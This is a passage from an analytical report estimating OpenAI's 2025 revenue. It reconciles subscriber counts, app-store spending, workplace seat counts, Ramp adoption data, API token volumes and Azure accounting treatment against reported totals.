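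The two Earnest Analytics results are hard to reconcile, since 71% after six months is lower than 74% after nine. They may cover different groups of customers, and people who cancelled and came back could raise the later figure. YipitData's result is probably too high because its data can miss cancellations by people who subscribe directly through OpenAI. The result also includes long-time subscribers, who are presumably less likely to cancel than new ones.

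Together, the figures imply that between 3% and 6% of subscribers left each month, or roughly 1 million to 1.7 million people on an average of 30 million subscribers. OpenAI gained about 32 million subscribers in 2025 after cancellations, so it must have had about 45 million to 50 million sign-ups, including some by people who signed up more than once.

Cancellations also help test the count of 47.5 million subscribers for the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. Between April and July 2025 it had gained almost 4 million a month after cancellations, so it must have signed up about 5 million a month. If it matched that pace in January and February and lost around 2 million subscribers a month, it had about 53 million by the end of February. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure of "more than 50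 million", although *Accelerating the next phase of AI* still used almost the same wording at the end of March.

### Spending in the mobile app

Appfigures, a firm that estimates sales in Apple's and Google's app stores, has published several figures for ChatGPT. They cover different periods:

| Period | Estimated spending in the ChatGPT app |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | $527 million |
| February 2025 | $99 million |
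| April 2025 | $212 million |
| January to July 2025 | $1.35 billion |
| 2025 up to about 18 December | $2.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $338 million |
| All of 2025 | $2.8 billion |

Quartz's *ChatGPT mobile app makes $2 billion, one $2.91 install at a time* gives the $1.35 billion, which covers only seven months; the full-year total was about twice that. The $2.5 billion comes from PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025* (2025), and the two full-year totals come from Appfigures' *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile*. The last two weeks of December explain about half of the $300 million difference between the two larger figures for 2025, and a revision presumably explains the rest.

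The monthly estimates are from Ariel's *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future*. They are probably gross, although according to a note at the end of the article, Appfigures' revenue estimates are net of the stores' fees unless otherwise specified. Ariel gives $45 million for July 2024, while Appfigures' *ChatGPT Scores Its Biggest Month of Revenue Ever* (2024) put that month's net revenue at $28 million. Adding back a 30% fee turns $28 million into $40 million, so the fee seems to account for most of the difference.

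If so, about 16 million people, or about a third of all consumer subscribers, were paying through the app in December 2025, at an average of just over $21 each. Ariel estimates 10 million to 12 million, but those subscribers would have to pay an average of $28 to $34. For that, between 4% and 8% of them would need to be on Pro, several times the share that Earnest Analytics found.

App spending gives only a minimum for consumer revenue, because it leaves out everyone who subscribes on OpenAI's website. It can't be scaled up to a reliable total, because the app's share of sales changed too much between 2024 and 2025. Consumer subscriptions brought in about $2.8 billion in 2024, if Friar's 75% held for the whole year, and the app accounted for 19% of that. If the app's share had still been 19% in 2025, consumer revenue would have been almost $15 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. People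 must have moved toward paying on their phones, so app spending overstates how fast consumer revenue grew.

It is also uncertain whether the stores' fees reduce OpenAI's reported revenue. Apple normally keeps 30% of a subscriber's payments in the first year and 15% after that, and Google keeps 15%. On $2.8 billion of spending, the two would have kept between $0.4 billion and $0.8 billion. Companies that sell subscriptions through app stores often record the customer's full payment as revenue and treat the fee as a cost. If OpenAI does this, the fees don't reduce its revenue, but its method isn't public.

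### The flat months in Europe

In October 2025, analysts at Deutsche Bank found that spending on ChatGPT had been flat for four months in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe*). They used transactions processed by outside financial institutions and concluded that OpenAI might be struggling to recruit new subscribers.

The finding may well be right for those five countries, but they had only 15% of ChatGPT's users. The worldwide counts suggest that subscribers grew by about a third over the same four months. If the five countries had 15% of subscribers and their numbers stayed flat, the number elsewhere rose by about 40%. App spending also kept growing, from an average of $193 million a month between January and July to about $290 million a month for the rest of the year.

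Edwards' article also puts OpenAI's paying subscribers at 20 million, a figure that was six months old. The July count of 35 million didn't become public until November, so the slowdown looked more serious in October than it does now.

### Whether consumer revenue was closer to $8 billion or $9 billion

The estimate of $7.7 billion to $8.1 billion at list prices supports a figure near $8 billion. The $9 billion implied by applying the executives' stated revenue shares to the audited total is much harder to reach. With 30.2 million subscribers, $8 billion requires an average payment of about $22 a month, and $9 billion requires almost $25. Assuming no tax or refunds, an average of $25 would require 2.7% of subscribers to be on Pro, about twice the maximum implied by OpenAI's forecasts. Alternatively, reaching $9 billion would have required an average of about 35 million subscribers, a number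 OpenAI reached only in July.

But subscriber counts don't contradict the executives' statements at the dates when they were made:

| Date | Annualized consumer revenue from subscriber counts | Annualized consumer revenue from executives' shares |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $4.0 billion | $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion |
| Early September 2025 | $9.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $11.5 billion to $12.2 billion | $12 billion |

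The estimates differ only for the full year, probably because of the revenue total used. OpenAI's run rates add up to about $12 billion for 2025, roughly $1 billion less than the $13.07 billion in its accounts. Consumers' 69% share is $8.3 billion of the lower total, which is close to the subscriber estimate, and $9 billion of the higher one. The closer match with the lower total suggests that little of the extra $1 billion came from consumers. SoftBank's payments remain the most obvious explanation for it.

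If OpenAI recorded its app sales after the highest fees, and another 8% went to tax, the $7.7 billion estimate of consumer revenue would fall to about $6.3 billion. Businesses would then have supplied more than half of the audited revenue, which is hard to believe when Friar put their share at only 40% at the end of the year. Either the deductions were smaller or OpenAI had more subscribers than its rounded counts.

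The two methods are also less independent than their agreement suggests, because OpenAI is the source of both the subscriber counts and the revenue shares its executives gave. The only outside measurement in the estimate is Earnest Analytics' figure for Pro, which dates from the first day of the year.

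## Workplace seats: seat counts and business spending data

OpenAI had roughly 8 million paid workplace seats at the end of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Dividing the reported $2 billion of business sales by the average number of seats gives $33 to $39 per seat per month, which fits OpenAI's prices at the time. No outside source measures this revenue directly. The payments company Ramp tracks how many of its American business customers pay OpenAI, but its data can't show how much OpenAI earned from workplace seats.

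### The seat counts

| Date | Count | Term used |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 600,000 | Enterprise users |
| September 2024 | 1 million | Enterprise users |
| February 2025 | 2 million | Paying business users |
| Early June 2025 | 3 million | Paying business users |
| Early August 2025 | 5 million | Enterprise seats |
| 5 November 2025 | More than 7 million | ChatGPT for Work seats |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 9 million | Paying business users |

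The 2024 counts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI reaches three million enterprise users, adds new ChatGPT business features*. Paoli's *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* (2025) gives the next two and explains that the 3 million were on Enterprise, Team and Edu. The August figure is from an interview with Friar, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025). OpenAI announced the last two, the first of them in *1 million business customers* (2025).

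All seven figures appear to count individual accounts, despite the different terms. Several outlets reported them as numbers of companies. VentureBeat's *OpenAI hits 3M business users and launches workplace tools* refers to 3 million "enterprise customers", and Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users* refers to 5 million "business customers". Friar made clear that the 5 million were seats.

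OpenAI's count of business customers, which includes every organisation that pays for ChatGPT seats or for the API, passed 1 million in November 2025. Maginative's figure of 5 million, from three months earlier, was not a count of these customers, though it was worded as one. By July 2026 the count had reached 2 million, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026).

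Seven million seats across a million customers is an average of seven per customer. The average among organisations with seats must be higher, because some of the million buy only the API.

OpenAI's November announcement also said that seats had grown 40% in two months, which implies 5 million seats in early September. But Friar had already reported 5 million on 7 August. Either growth stalled in August, or OpenAI was comparing the new count with the last one it had published. Both explanations give nearly the same average seat count for the year.

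### Revenue per seat

The number of seats rose from a little under 2 million at the start of 2025 to about 8 million at the end, if it grew steadily between announcements. The midpoint is about 5 million:

$2 billion ÷ 5 million = $400 a year, or $33 a month

That average is too high, because OpenAI did not reach 5 million seats until August. Drawing straight lines between the counts and weighting each by its length gives an average of about 4.3 million:

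$2 billion ÷ 4.3 million = $465 a year, or $39 a month

Rounding in the $2 billion figure affects the estimate of revenue per seat more than the choice of average does. If the true figure was between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, revenue per seat was between $29 and $48 a month.

According to Beam's *ChatGPT Enterprise pricing*, a Business seat cost $25 or $30 a month throughout 2025 and until OpenAI cut the price by $5 on 2 April 2026. Another vendor's guide, also titled *ChatGPT Enterprise pricing*, puts a typical Enterprise contract at about $60 per seat a month and most between $45 and $75, with a minimum of 150 seats. These guides describe 2026 prices and rely on buyers' reports of their own deals, so they are rough evidence for 2025.

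An average of $39 falls between the Business and Enterprise prices, as expected. The year's revenue would have been $1.3 billion if every seat had cost $25 a month, and $3.1 billion if every seat had cost $60.

The seat count is further evidence that the $2 billion in reported business sales excludes the API. OpenAI expected about $2 billion from the API in 2025, and if business sales had included that, almost nothing would have been left for more than 4 million paid seats.

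If the $2 billion included all of SoftBank's $867 million, the rest would come to only $22 per seat per month, less than the price of the cheapest Business seat. OpenAI therefore probably counted at least part of SoftBank's money elsewhere. But the figure could also be low because there were many very cheap seats, or because OpenAI rounded $2.4 billion down to $2 billion.

### Discounts, education plans and credits

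The share of seats on Enterprise can't be worked out from the average price alone, because it depends on what Enterprise seats cost. If Business seats brought in an average of $27 a month and all other seats were Enterprise, an overall average of $39 would mean that about a third of seats were Enterprise at $60 a month, or two-thirds at $45.

Discounts make the lower Enterprise prices more believable. The Information reported that OpenAI had begun offering cheaper ChatGPT Enterprise seats to customers who signed broad contracts. Customers who also bought tools such as Deep Research or Codex, or committed to more API use, got 10% to 20% off, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s discount war with Microsoft sparks enterprise shakeup as partners become rivals*. That would reduce the price of a $60 seat to between $48 and $54.

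These deals also make it harder to separate seat revenue from API revenue. Suppose a customer buys $1 million of seats and $1 million of API use at list prices, and OpenAI takes 20% off the seats. The contract would list $800,000 for seats and $1 million for the API. American accounting rules generally require companies to spread a discount on a package across everything in it, so OpenAI might record $900,000 for each.

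Education and government seats pull the average down further. Atonement Licensing's *ChatGPT Enterprise pricing 2026*, a weak source, gives a price of $10 a month for Edu. If a million of the 4.3 million seats were on Edu at that price, the others would have had to average about $47. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 a year per agency. It has not said whether its seat counts include those accounts. If they do, the accounts add users but almost no revenue.

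Credits have the opposite effect, because they add to a company's bill without adding seats. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it earned from credits in 2025.

Whatever the mix, annualized seat revenue at the end of the year was much higher than the full-year figure. Eight million seats at $33 to $39 a month would bring in $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion a year. That is less than half of the $8 billion enterprise run rate that Friar's 60-40 split implies.

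### Where Codex revenue belongs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, brings in revenue in all three categories. In 2025, OpenAI included it in ChatGPT plans for individuals and workplaces, and developers could also pay by the token to use Codex models through the API. Codex revenue is best classified by who pays and for which product. A programmer's Plus subscription is consumer revenue, an employer's seat is workplace revenue, and a bill for tokens is API revenue. Credits that a company buys for extra Codex use in ChatGPT belong with its seats, even though they depend on usage.

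OpenAI has not said whether it follows this rule. Its December 2025 enterprise report discusses Codex under the heading "Developer and API workflows", which might suggest that all Codex revenue belongs to the API. But *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) treats Codex as part of the ChatGPT Enterprise package. The current terms in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* make the division less clear, because they include a Codex seat that has no access to ChatGPT and is billed entirely by usage.

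The question makes little difference for 2025 because Codex was still small. OpenAI reported 1.6 million weekly users in late February 2026, more than triple the number at the start of the year, so Codex had at most about 530,000 when 2025 ended. A month later, OpenAI reported 2 million, five times the level three months earlier, which implies about 400,000. Half a million users paying $50 a month would bring in $300 million over a full year, but Codex had far fewer users for most of 2025. OpenAI said in November that usage was ten times the August level.

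Codex matters much more to revenue in 2026 than it did in 2025. By June, it produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

### OpenAI's December 2025 report

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI*, published on 8 December 2025, repeats the count of more than 7 million workplace seats and reports that Enterprise seats grew about ninefold in a year. Total workplace seats grew about fivefold over the same period, so Enterprise's share of them nearly doubled. Since Enterprise seats usually cost more than Business seats, the average price per seat probably rose during 2025, unless discounts or Edu accounts offset the change. OpenAI describes Edu as a variant of Enterprise, and it is unclear whether the ninefold figure includes it.

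Weekly messages from Enterprise users grew about eightfold from November 2024, while the average worker sent 30% more. Together, those figures imply that the number of people sending messages grew about sixfold:

8 ÷ 1.3 = 6.2

If seats grew ninefold and active users only sixfold, the share of seats in use fell by about a third. That would be expected if large employers had recently bought accounts for thousands of staff who hadn't started using them. OpenAI earns as much from an unused seat as from a used one until the contract ends, but the employer may then renew fewer seats. The figures are rounded, though, and OpenAI doesn't define "average worker", so the drop may be smaller.

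One chart in the report shows that the number of paying business customers grew by 143% worldwide, or 2.4-fold, but elsewhere OpenAI puts customer growth in the median industry at more than sixfold. The first figure probably covers a different group of customers from the second, perhaps all businesses rather than only those on Enterprise. If so, seats grew about twice as fast as customers, and much of the growth came from more seats per customer.

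OpenAI's report drew on usage data from its enterprise customers and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing the size or origin of those companies, or whether it surveyed only people who use its products. This seriously weakens the survey's findings about time saved, but it doesn't affect the seat counts, which OpenAI presumably took from its own customer records. OpenAI was also trying to sell to the businesses it was writing for, and it chose to publish the growth rate of Enterprise seats but not their number or any revenue figures.

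In a later OpenAI paper, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for all customers grew about sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. For customers that had already joined by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the total increase.

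Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, noticed a graph showing almost flat usage from October to December 2025 and concluded that OpenAI's enterprise sales had a rough quarter. The graph tracks tokens rather than sales, and employers pay for workplace seats however little their staff use them. OpenAI had 7 million of these seats in early November and 9 million in late February. Forlini also points out that two of the OpenAI report's five authors are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors; the other three work for OpenAI.

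### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. For its AI Index, Ramp uses software to read its customers' receipts and bills. It counts a business as paying for OpenAI in any month when the business spends anything on OpenAI's products.

| Month | Share of businesses on Ramp paying OpenAI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 32% |
| November 2025 | 34.8% |
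| December 2025 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% |

The December figure was a record at the time, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026). That month, 16.7% of businesses paid Anthropic and 46.6% paid for AI of any kind. In date order, the other figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Ramp (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

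Figures from mid-2026 onward are not comparable with these because Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a new method, meant partly to capture more enterprise spending. The new method put OpenAI at 39.5%, and the apparent recovery from 32.3% may come largely from the change in method. The change also suggests that the 2025 figures missed some large customers.

Ramp's customers aren't typical of American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reports that they lean toward early adopters of new technology. Ramp agrees that its customers grow faster and are keener on technology than average, though software startups make up less than 10% of them.

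The size bias in Ramp's data depends on the comparison. The typical Ramp customer is larger than most American firms, by Ramp's own account, but probably much smaller than the companies that buy the most ChatGPT Enterprise seats. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that the median adopter among US public companies had 2,934 employees. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) classes any business with 100 or more employees as large, so the index can't separate a firm of 150 people from one of 50,000.

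Ramp acknowledges that it misses companies whose staff use free tools or their own accounts. But it may also count a company as an OpenAI customer because one employee put a $20 Plus subscription on a company card, even though OpenAI counts that $20 as consumer revenue.

### Why a share of firms is not a share of revenue

Ramp's index counts each paying firm once, however much it spends. A ten-person studio with two Business seats might pay OpenAI $60 a month, while a bank with 3,000 Enterprise seats at $50 each would pay $150,000, or 2,500 times as much.

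Real spending is at least as uneven. According to Ramp, the median firm paying for AI in September 2026 spent $15.70 per employee per month across all AI vendors, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,567.53. The gap may have been smaller in 2025, but a few heavy spenders could still have supplied much of the revenue.

The two measures can grow at very different rates. Between April and December 2025, OpenAI's share of firms on Ramp rose by about 15%, while its workplace seats worldwide roughly tripled. Much of the difference presumably came from existing customers buying more seats and from customers outside the US.

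The share of firms paying for OpenAI's models reached a record in December, but Business Insider's *OpenAI will focus on 'practical adoption' of AI in 2026, CFO says* misreported this as a record for business spending. Ramp found that spending on both OpenAI's subscriptions and its API grew that month, but it published no amounts.

Many firms also pay more than one AI company. Figures that Axios reported in February 2026 imply that about 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and that about 43% of OpenAI's customers paid both. Axios described the 79% as the share of OpenAI's customers who also paid Anthropic, but it must have reversed the two companies, because that would be 28% of all businesses on Ramp and only 19.5% paid Anthropic at all. A firm that pays both counts fully for each, even if it spends nine-tenths of its AI budget with one of them.

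## The API: Altman's January 2026 statement and outside measurements

No OpenAI executive has said publicly how much the API earned in 2025. The best available figure is the forecast of about $2 billion that OpenAI showed investors in September. The closest thing to an update came on 22 January 2026, when Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in the past month "just from our API business". That increase is large for a product of this size, which suggests the API was earning much more around the end of 2025 than its average for the year. But his statement doesn't give the API's total revenue, and the outside measurements are too rough to supply it.

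### An increase in yearly pace

Altman was describing a change in annualized revenue, so dividing by twelve gives the change in monthly revenue:

$1 billion ÷ 12 = $83 million

If the API took in $300 million in one month, for example, it took in at least $383 million in the next.

Some reports misreported this as $1 billion of revenue in a month, twelve times too much. Briefly's *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month from something* carries a Business Insider headline with this mistake, although the article quotes Altman correctly. An API that earned $1 billion a month would have a run rate of $12 billion, but Friar's 60-40 split leaves only about $8 billion for all of OpenAI's enterprise revenue at the end of 2025, including workplace seats.

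The $1 billion is the increase in the API's annualized revenue, not the total, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* points out. The article compares it with OpenAI's total annualized revenue of $20 billion, of which it is about 5%. The increase was much larger relative to the API's own revenue. If the API earned $2 billion in 2025, it averaged $167 million a month, so its monthly revenue rose by half of that average in about thirty days.

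If Altman meant the month before his post, it began on 22 December and fell mostly in 2026, so the increase can have added only a few million dollars to 2025 revenue. He may instead have been comparing December with November, the last two complete calendar months. In that case the whole $83 million belongs to 2025, but it is still only 0.6% of the year's revenue. The difference matters more for the API's run rate at the end of December, which would be up to $1 billion higher if he was comparing calendar months.

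### The API's share of growth in early 2026

The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $25 billion in February 2026. The December figure, which came from two people, equals $1.78 billion a month, near the middle of the $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion range suggested by OpenAI's revenue in early 2026.

The run rate therefore grew by about $3.6 billion in two months. If the API added $1 billion in each of them, it supplied 56% of the growth:

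$2 billion ÷ $3.6 billion = 56%

Friar's rounder figure of "more than $20 billion" for December gives growth of $5 billion and reduces the API's share of that growth to 40%. The Information's figure is more precise, so 56% is the better estimate, but it assumes the API added $1 billion in each of the two months. If the API added $1 billion in one month and nothing in the other, its share was 28%.

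The API probably didn't keep adding $1 billion a month to OpenAI's annual run rate through March. Friar's 40% enterprise share would be about $8.6 billion of a $21.4 billion run rate. Three months of API growth at that pace would have raised enterprise revenue to $11.6 billion, or 48% of the $24 billion a year that OpenAI reported on 31 March, even if workplace seats had added nothing. OpenAI described the enterprise share then as "more than 40%" and expected it to reach half by the end of 2026. If the share had already been 48%, OpenAI would probably have expected to reach half sooner. This isn't conclusive, because Friar may have rounded the share up to 40%, but it fits Brockman's later description of a difficult first half of the year.

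### The missing starting level

Altman's post gives the size of the increase but not the starting level, so it can't show the API's percentage growth.

| API run rate before the increase | Run rate after | Growth in one month |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| $3.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 29% |
| $5 billion | $6 billion | 20% |

The middle row is the one that best fits OpenAI's forecast. Suppose the API began 2025 with a run rate of $1 billion, the level The Information reported for March 2024, and then grew by the same percentage every month. To earn $2 billion over the year, it had to end with a run rate of about $3.5 billion:

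(3.5 − 1) ÷ ln(3.5 ÷ 1) = 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = $2 billion

That path requires 11% monthly growth, so a 29% jump would have been a sudden acceleration. Alternatively, the API was already well above $3.5 billion in December, and either its growth came unusually late in the year or it earned more than $2 billion. Altman's post doesn't include enough information to tell which.

He also didn't say how many customers the growth came from or how long they had committed to stay. A thousand new customers each spending $83,000 a month would produce the same increase as one spending $83 million a month, but in the second case OpenAI could lose the whole increase if that one customer cancelled.

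OpenAI may not have earned the extra money yet when Altman made his statement. Companies sometimes calculate recurring revenue by adding up the next twelve months of signed contracts, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's summary of a Bloomberg report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If Altman used that method, a big contract signed in January could count in full before the customer had used any tokens. It seems unlikely that he did, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it multiplied current monthly revenue by twelve, but he didn't state his method.

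### Why API revenue rose

Altman gave no reason for the growth beyond praising the API team. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI adds $1B in API ARR in a single month* (2026) attributes it to deals with large companies, including a major contract with ServiceNow, which makes software for running corporate departments. This is weak evidence because the digest doesn't give the contract's value, and a single deal would have to be very large to explain much of an $83 million monthly increase.

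Coding tools are a more convincing explanation. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, You and Bye (2026) suggest that AI coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to cause the surge in revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They date the change to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but many coding tools let programmers choose between models from several companies, and when a programmer picks an OpenAI model, the toolmaker pays OpenAI through the API. OpenAI's own Codex contributes less to API revenue, because most people who used it in 2025 did so through a ChatGPT plan.

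New models also bring in customers. In its March 2026 announcement, OpenAI credited GPT-5.4 with record use for work done by AI agents. OpenAI had only recently launched the model, so it may have helped in the spring but can't explain Altman's January figure.

### Token volumes

OpenAI has announced how many tokens its API handles, which gives a measure of use that doesn't depend on revenue.

| Date | Tokens per minute |
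|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 million |
| 6 October 2025 | 6 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | More than 15 billion |

Altman gave the first two figures at the company's developer conference, and *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) recorded them as he spoke. OpenAI's conference page (2025) also gives the 6 billion figure.

If the 2023 figure dates from that year's November conference, token volume grew by about 16% a month until October 2025 and by about 17% a month from then until March. There is therefore no sign in the token figures that growth sped up over the winter. But a six-month average could easily hide a single exceptional month, and revenue can jump without a similar jump in token volume if customers move to more expensive models.

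Multiplying the API's tokens by GPT-5's list price overestimates its revenue. October's six billion tokens a minute is about 3.2 quadrillion a year. GPT-5 cost $2.25 for a million tokens sent and 100,000 produced, and at that rate the API would have been bringing in about $6.5 billion a year, more than three times the forecast for 2025. Part of the gap is because October's volume was above the year's average, but customers must also have paid much less per token than GPT-5's list price, through discounts or by using smaller models.

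API prices varied too widely to calculate revenue more accurately. At its October conference, OpenAI launched GPT-5 Pro in the API at $15 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens, twelve times the price of GPT-5. It also launched a small voice model that cost 70% less than the larger version. Revenue would change considerably if a few percent of tokens moved from one end of that price range to the other.

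Token volume at least gives a way to check whether Altman's figure is believable. On the growth path described above, the API's run rate in early October was about $2.6 billion, or 82 cents per million tokens. If revenue per token had stayed the same, 15 billion tokens a minute would have meant a run rate of $6.5 billion by the end of March, an average increase of almost $0.7 billion a month. At that pace, an increase of $1 billion in one especially good month is plausible. If revenue per token fell by a third, however, the average increase would have been only about $0.3 billion a month, and the month Altman described would have accounted for more than half of the period's growth.

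The number of developers is less useful. Altman compared 2 million developers in 2023 with 4 million in 2025, but the 2023 figure counts weekly users of the platform, while the 2025 figure counts everyone who had ever built something with OpenAI's models. The number of active developers may therefore have more than doubled or hardly changed.

### Sales through Azure

OpenAI's API revenue understates how much customers spent on its models, because many of them bought access from Microsoft. OpenAI books these sales net, recording only the share that Microsoft passes on. Anthropic, which sells its models through Amazon and other cloud companies, books such sales gross. Mills explains that it records everything the customer pays as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense.

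The table below extends that example to OpenAI. It uses the reported 20% rate for payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assumed 20% share kept by Anthropic's cloud partner.

| A customer spends $100 on | Revenue recorded | Partner's share recorded as a cost | Left for the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model, bought from OpenAI | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| An OpenAI model, bought through Azure (net) | $20 | – | $20 |
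| The same Azure sale, if OpenAI booked it gross | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| An Anthropic model, bought through a cloud partner (gross) | $100 | $20 | $80 |

The second and third rows describe the same sale. Booking it gross makes revenue five times as large, but OpenAI keeps $20 either way.

Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills interviewed. In April 2026 Dresser told OpenAI's staff in an internal memo that Anthropic's treatment of cloud sales made its run rate about $8 billion too high, according to Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). She was describing a competitor, so her figure is somewhat suspect, but the two companies do use different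 methods.

Microsoft's payments give a rough idea of how much API use OpenAI's accounts leave out. If the $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025 was 20% of its own sales, those sales came to about $1.5 billion:

$303 million ÷ 20% = $1.5 billion

The $1.5 billion is an upper estimate for Azure, because the payments also cover Bing, according to a TechCrunch source cited in AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025). Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed the 20% rate. Adding this estimate to the $2 billion forecast for OpenAI's own API gives up to $3.5 billion in customer spending on OpenAI's models through an API in 2025, 75% more than OpenAI's own API revenue.

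Gross booking would have raised OpenAI's total revenue for the year by about $1.2 billion, or 9%. All of the increase would have been business revenue, so the consumer share would have been lower.

Microsoft's position limited OpenAI's API sales in another way. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, any API product it developed with another company had to run exclusively on Azure. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser complained in the same memo that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. OpenAI had just signed a large deal with Amazon, so she had an incentive to play up the problem. But companies that preferred to buy AI through Amazon could get Anthropic's models there in 2025, so OpenAI probably lost some API revenue.

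### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, but these payments are a cost and don't reduce the revenue OpenAI records. Documents that Zitron obtained show payments of $493.8 million in 2024 and about $866 million in the first nine months of 2025.

Dividing those payments by 20% understates OpenAI's revenue. The result for the first nine months of 2025 is $4.3 billion, the same amount OpenAI told shareholders it had taken in during the first six. TechCrunch's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, is that the payments are net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI.

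Subtracting Microsoft's payments to OpenAI explains less than half of the gap. OpenAI's revenue for the nine months was probably about $7.6 billion, based on the first-half figure and the monthly run rates. A 20% share would be $1.5 billion, about $650 million more than the documents show, and Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in all of 2025. Some of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the share, or OpenAI may have paid Microsoft several months late. Until someone explains the rest of the gap, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft don't help us estimate what the API earned.

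Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's sales but will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. The cap is US$38 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, which cites The Information. Azure sales therefore added to OpenAI's revenue in 2025 but stopped doing so in spring 2026, which complicates comparisons between 2025 and later years.

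### The $50 billion and $70 billion run rates

Differences between gross and net booking also featured in confusing reports about OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026. In November, Blake (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that the run rate "was revised down" from about $70 billion to $50 billion. The original reports give two figures from different people and don't describe a revision by OpenAI.

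On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported the higher figure, citing sources familiar with the company's finances. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported a run rate approaching $50 billion and traced the $70 billion figure to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, collects competing accounts of the $70 billion figure's origin. The Information heard that it was one investor's estimate, made after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. A source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI, but Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors.

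Actual revenue supports the lower figure, $50 billion. If the run rate grew 70% to $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, which is reasonable because second-quarter revenue averaged $26.8 billion annualized. Steady growth from $29 billion to $50 billion would produce $9.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and Brockman put the quarter at about $10 billion. If the run rate had reached $70 billion at the end of September, third-quarter revenue would have been about $13.6 billion.

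The investor may have applied Friar's 70% to the wrong starting point. The run rate reported for mid-August was $40 billion, and 1.7 times that is $68 billion. This is a guess, and Mills's sources say the $70 billion was a deliberate attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. But according to 董, investors who tried that conversion concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately. OpenAI also told investors in October that it expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, so the same number is now also a legitimate forecast.

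This shows that comparing OpenAI's API business with Anthropic's from run rates alone is risky. It does not change the revenue recorded for 2025.

### The Menlo Ventures survey

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures compared providers by asking customers. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 27% of what companies spent on language models through APIs in 2025, behind Anthropic's 40% and ahead of Google's 21%. OpenAI's share was 50% in 2023.

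Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it discloses in the report with an asterisk. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the firm benefits if people believe Anthropic leads the market, and it made several judgments that outsiders can't check.

The survey covered 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies, and an independent research firm helped conduct it between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads used each model, not their API bills. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and adjusted them to fit published financial information. The shares are therefore estimates of spending based on use, and they could easily overstate spending on cheap models and understate it on expensive ones.

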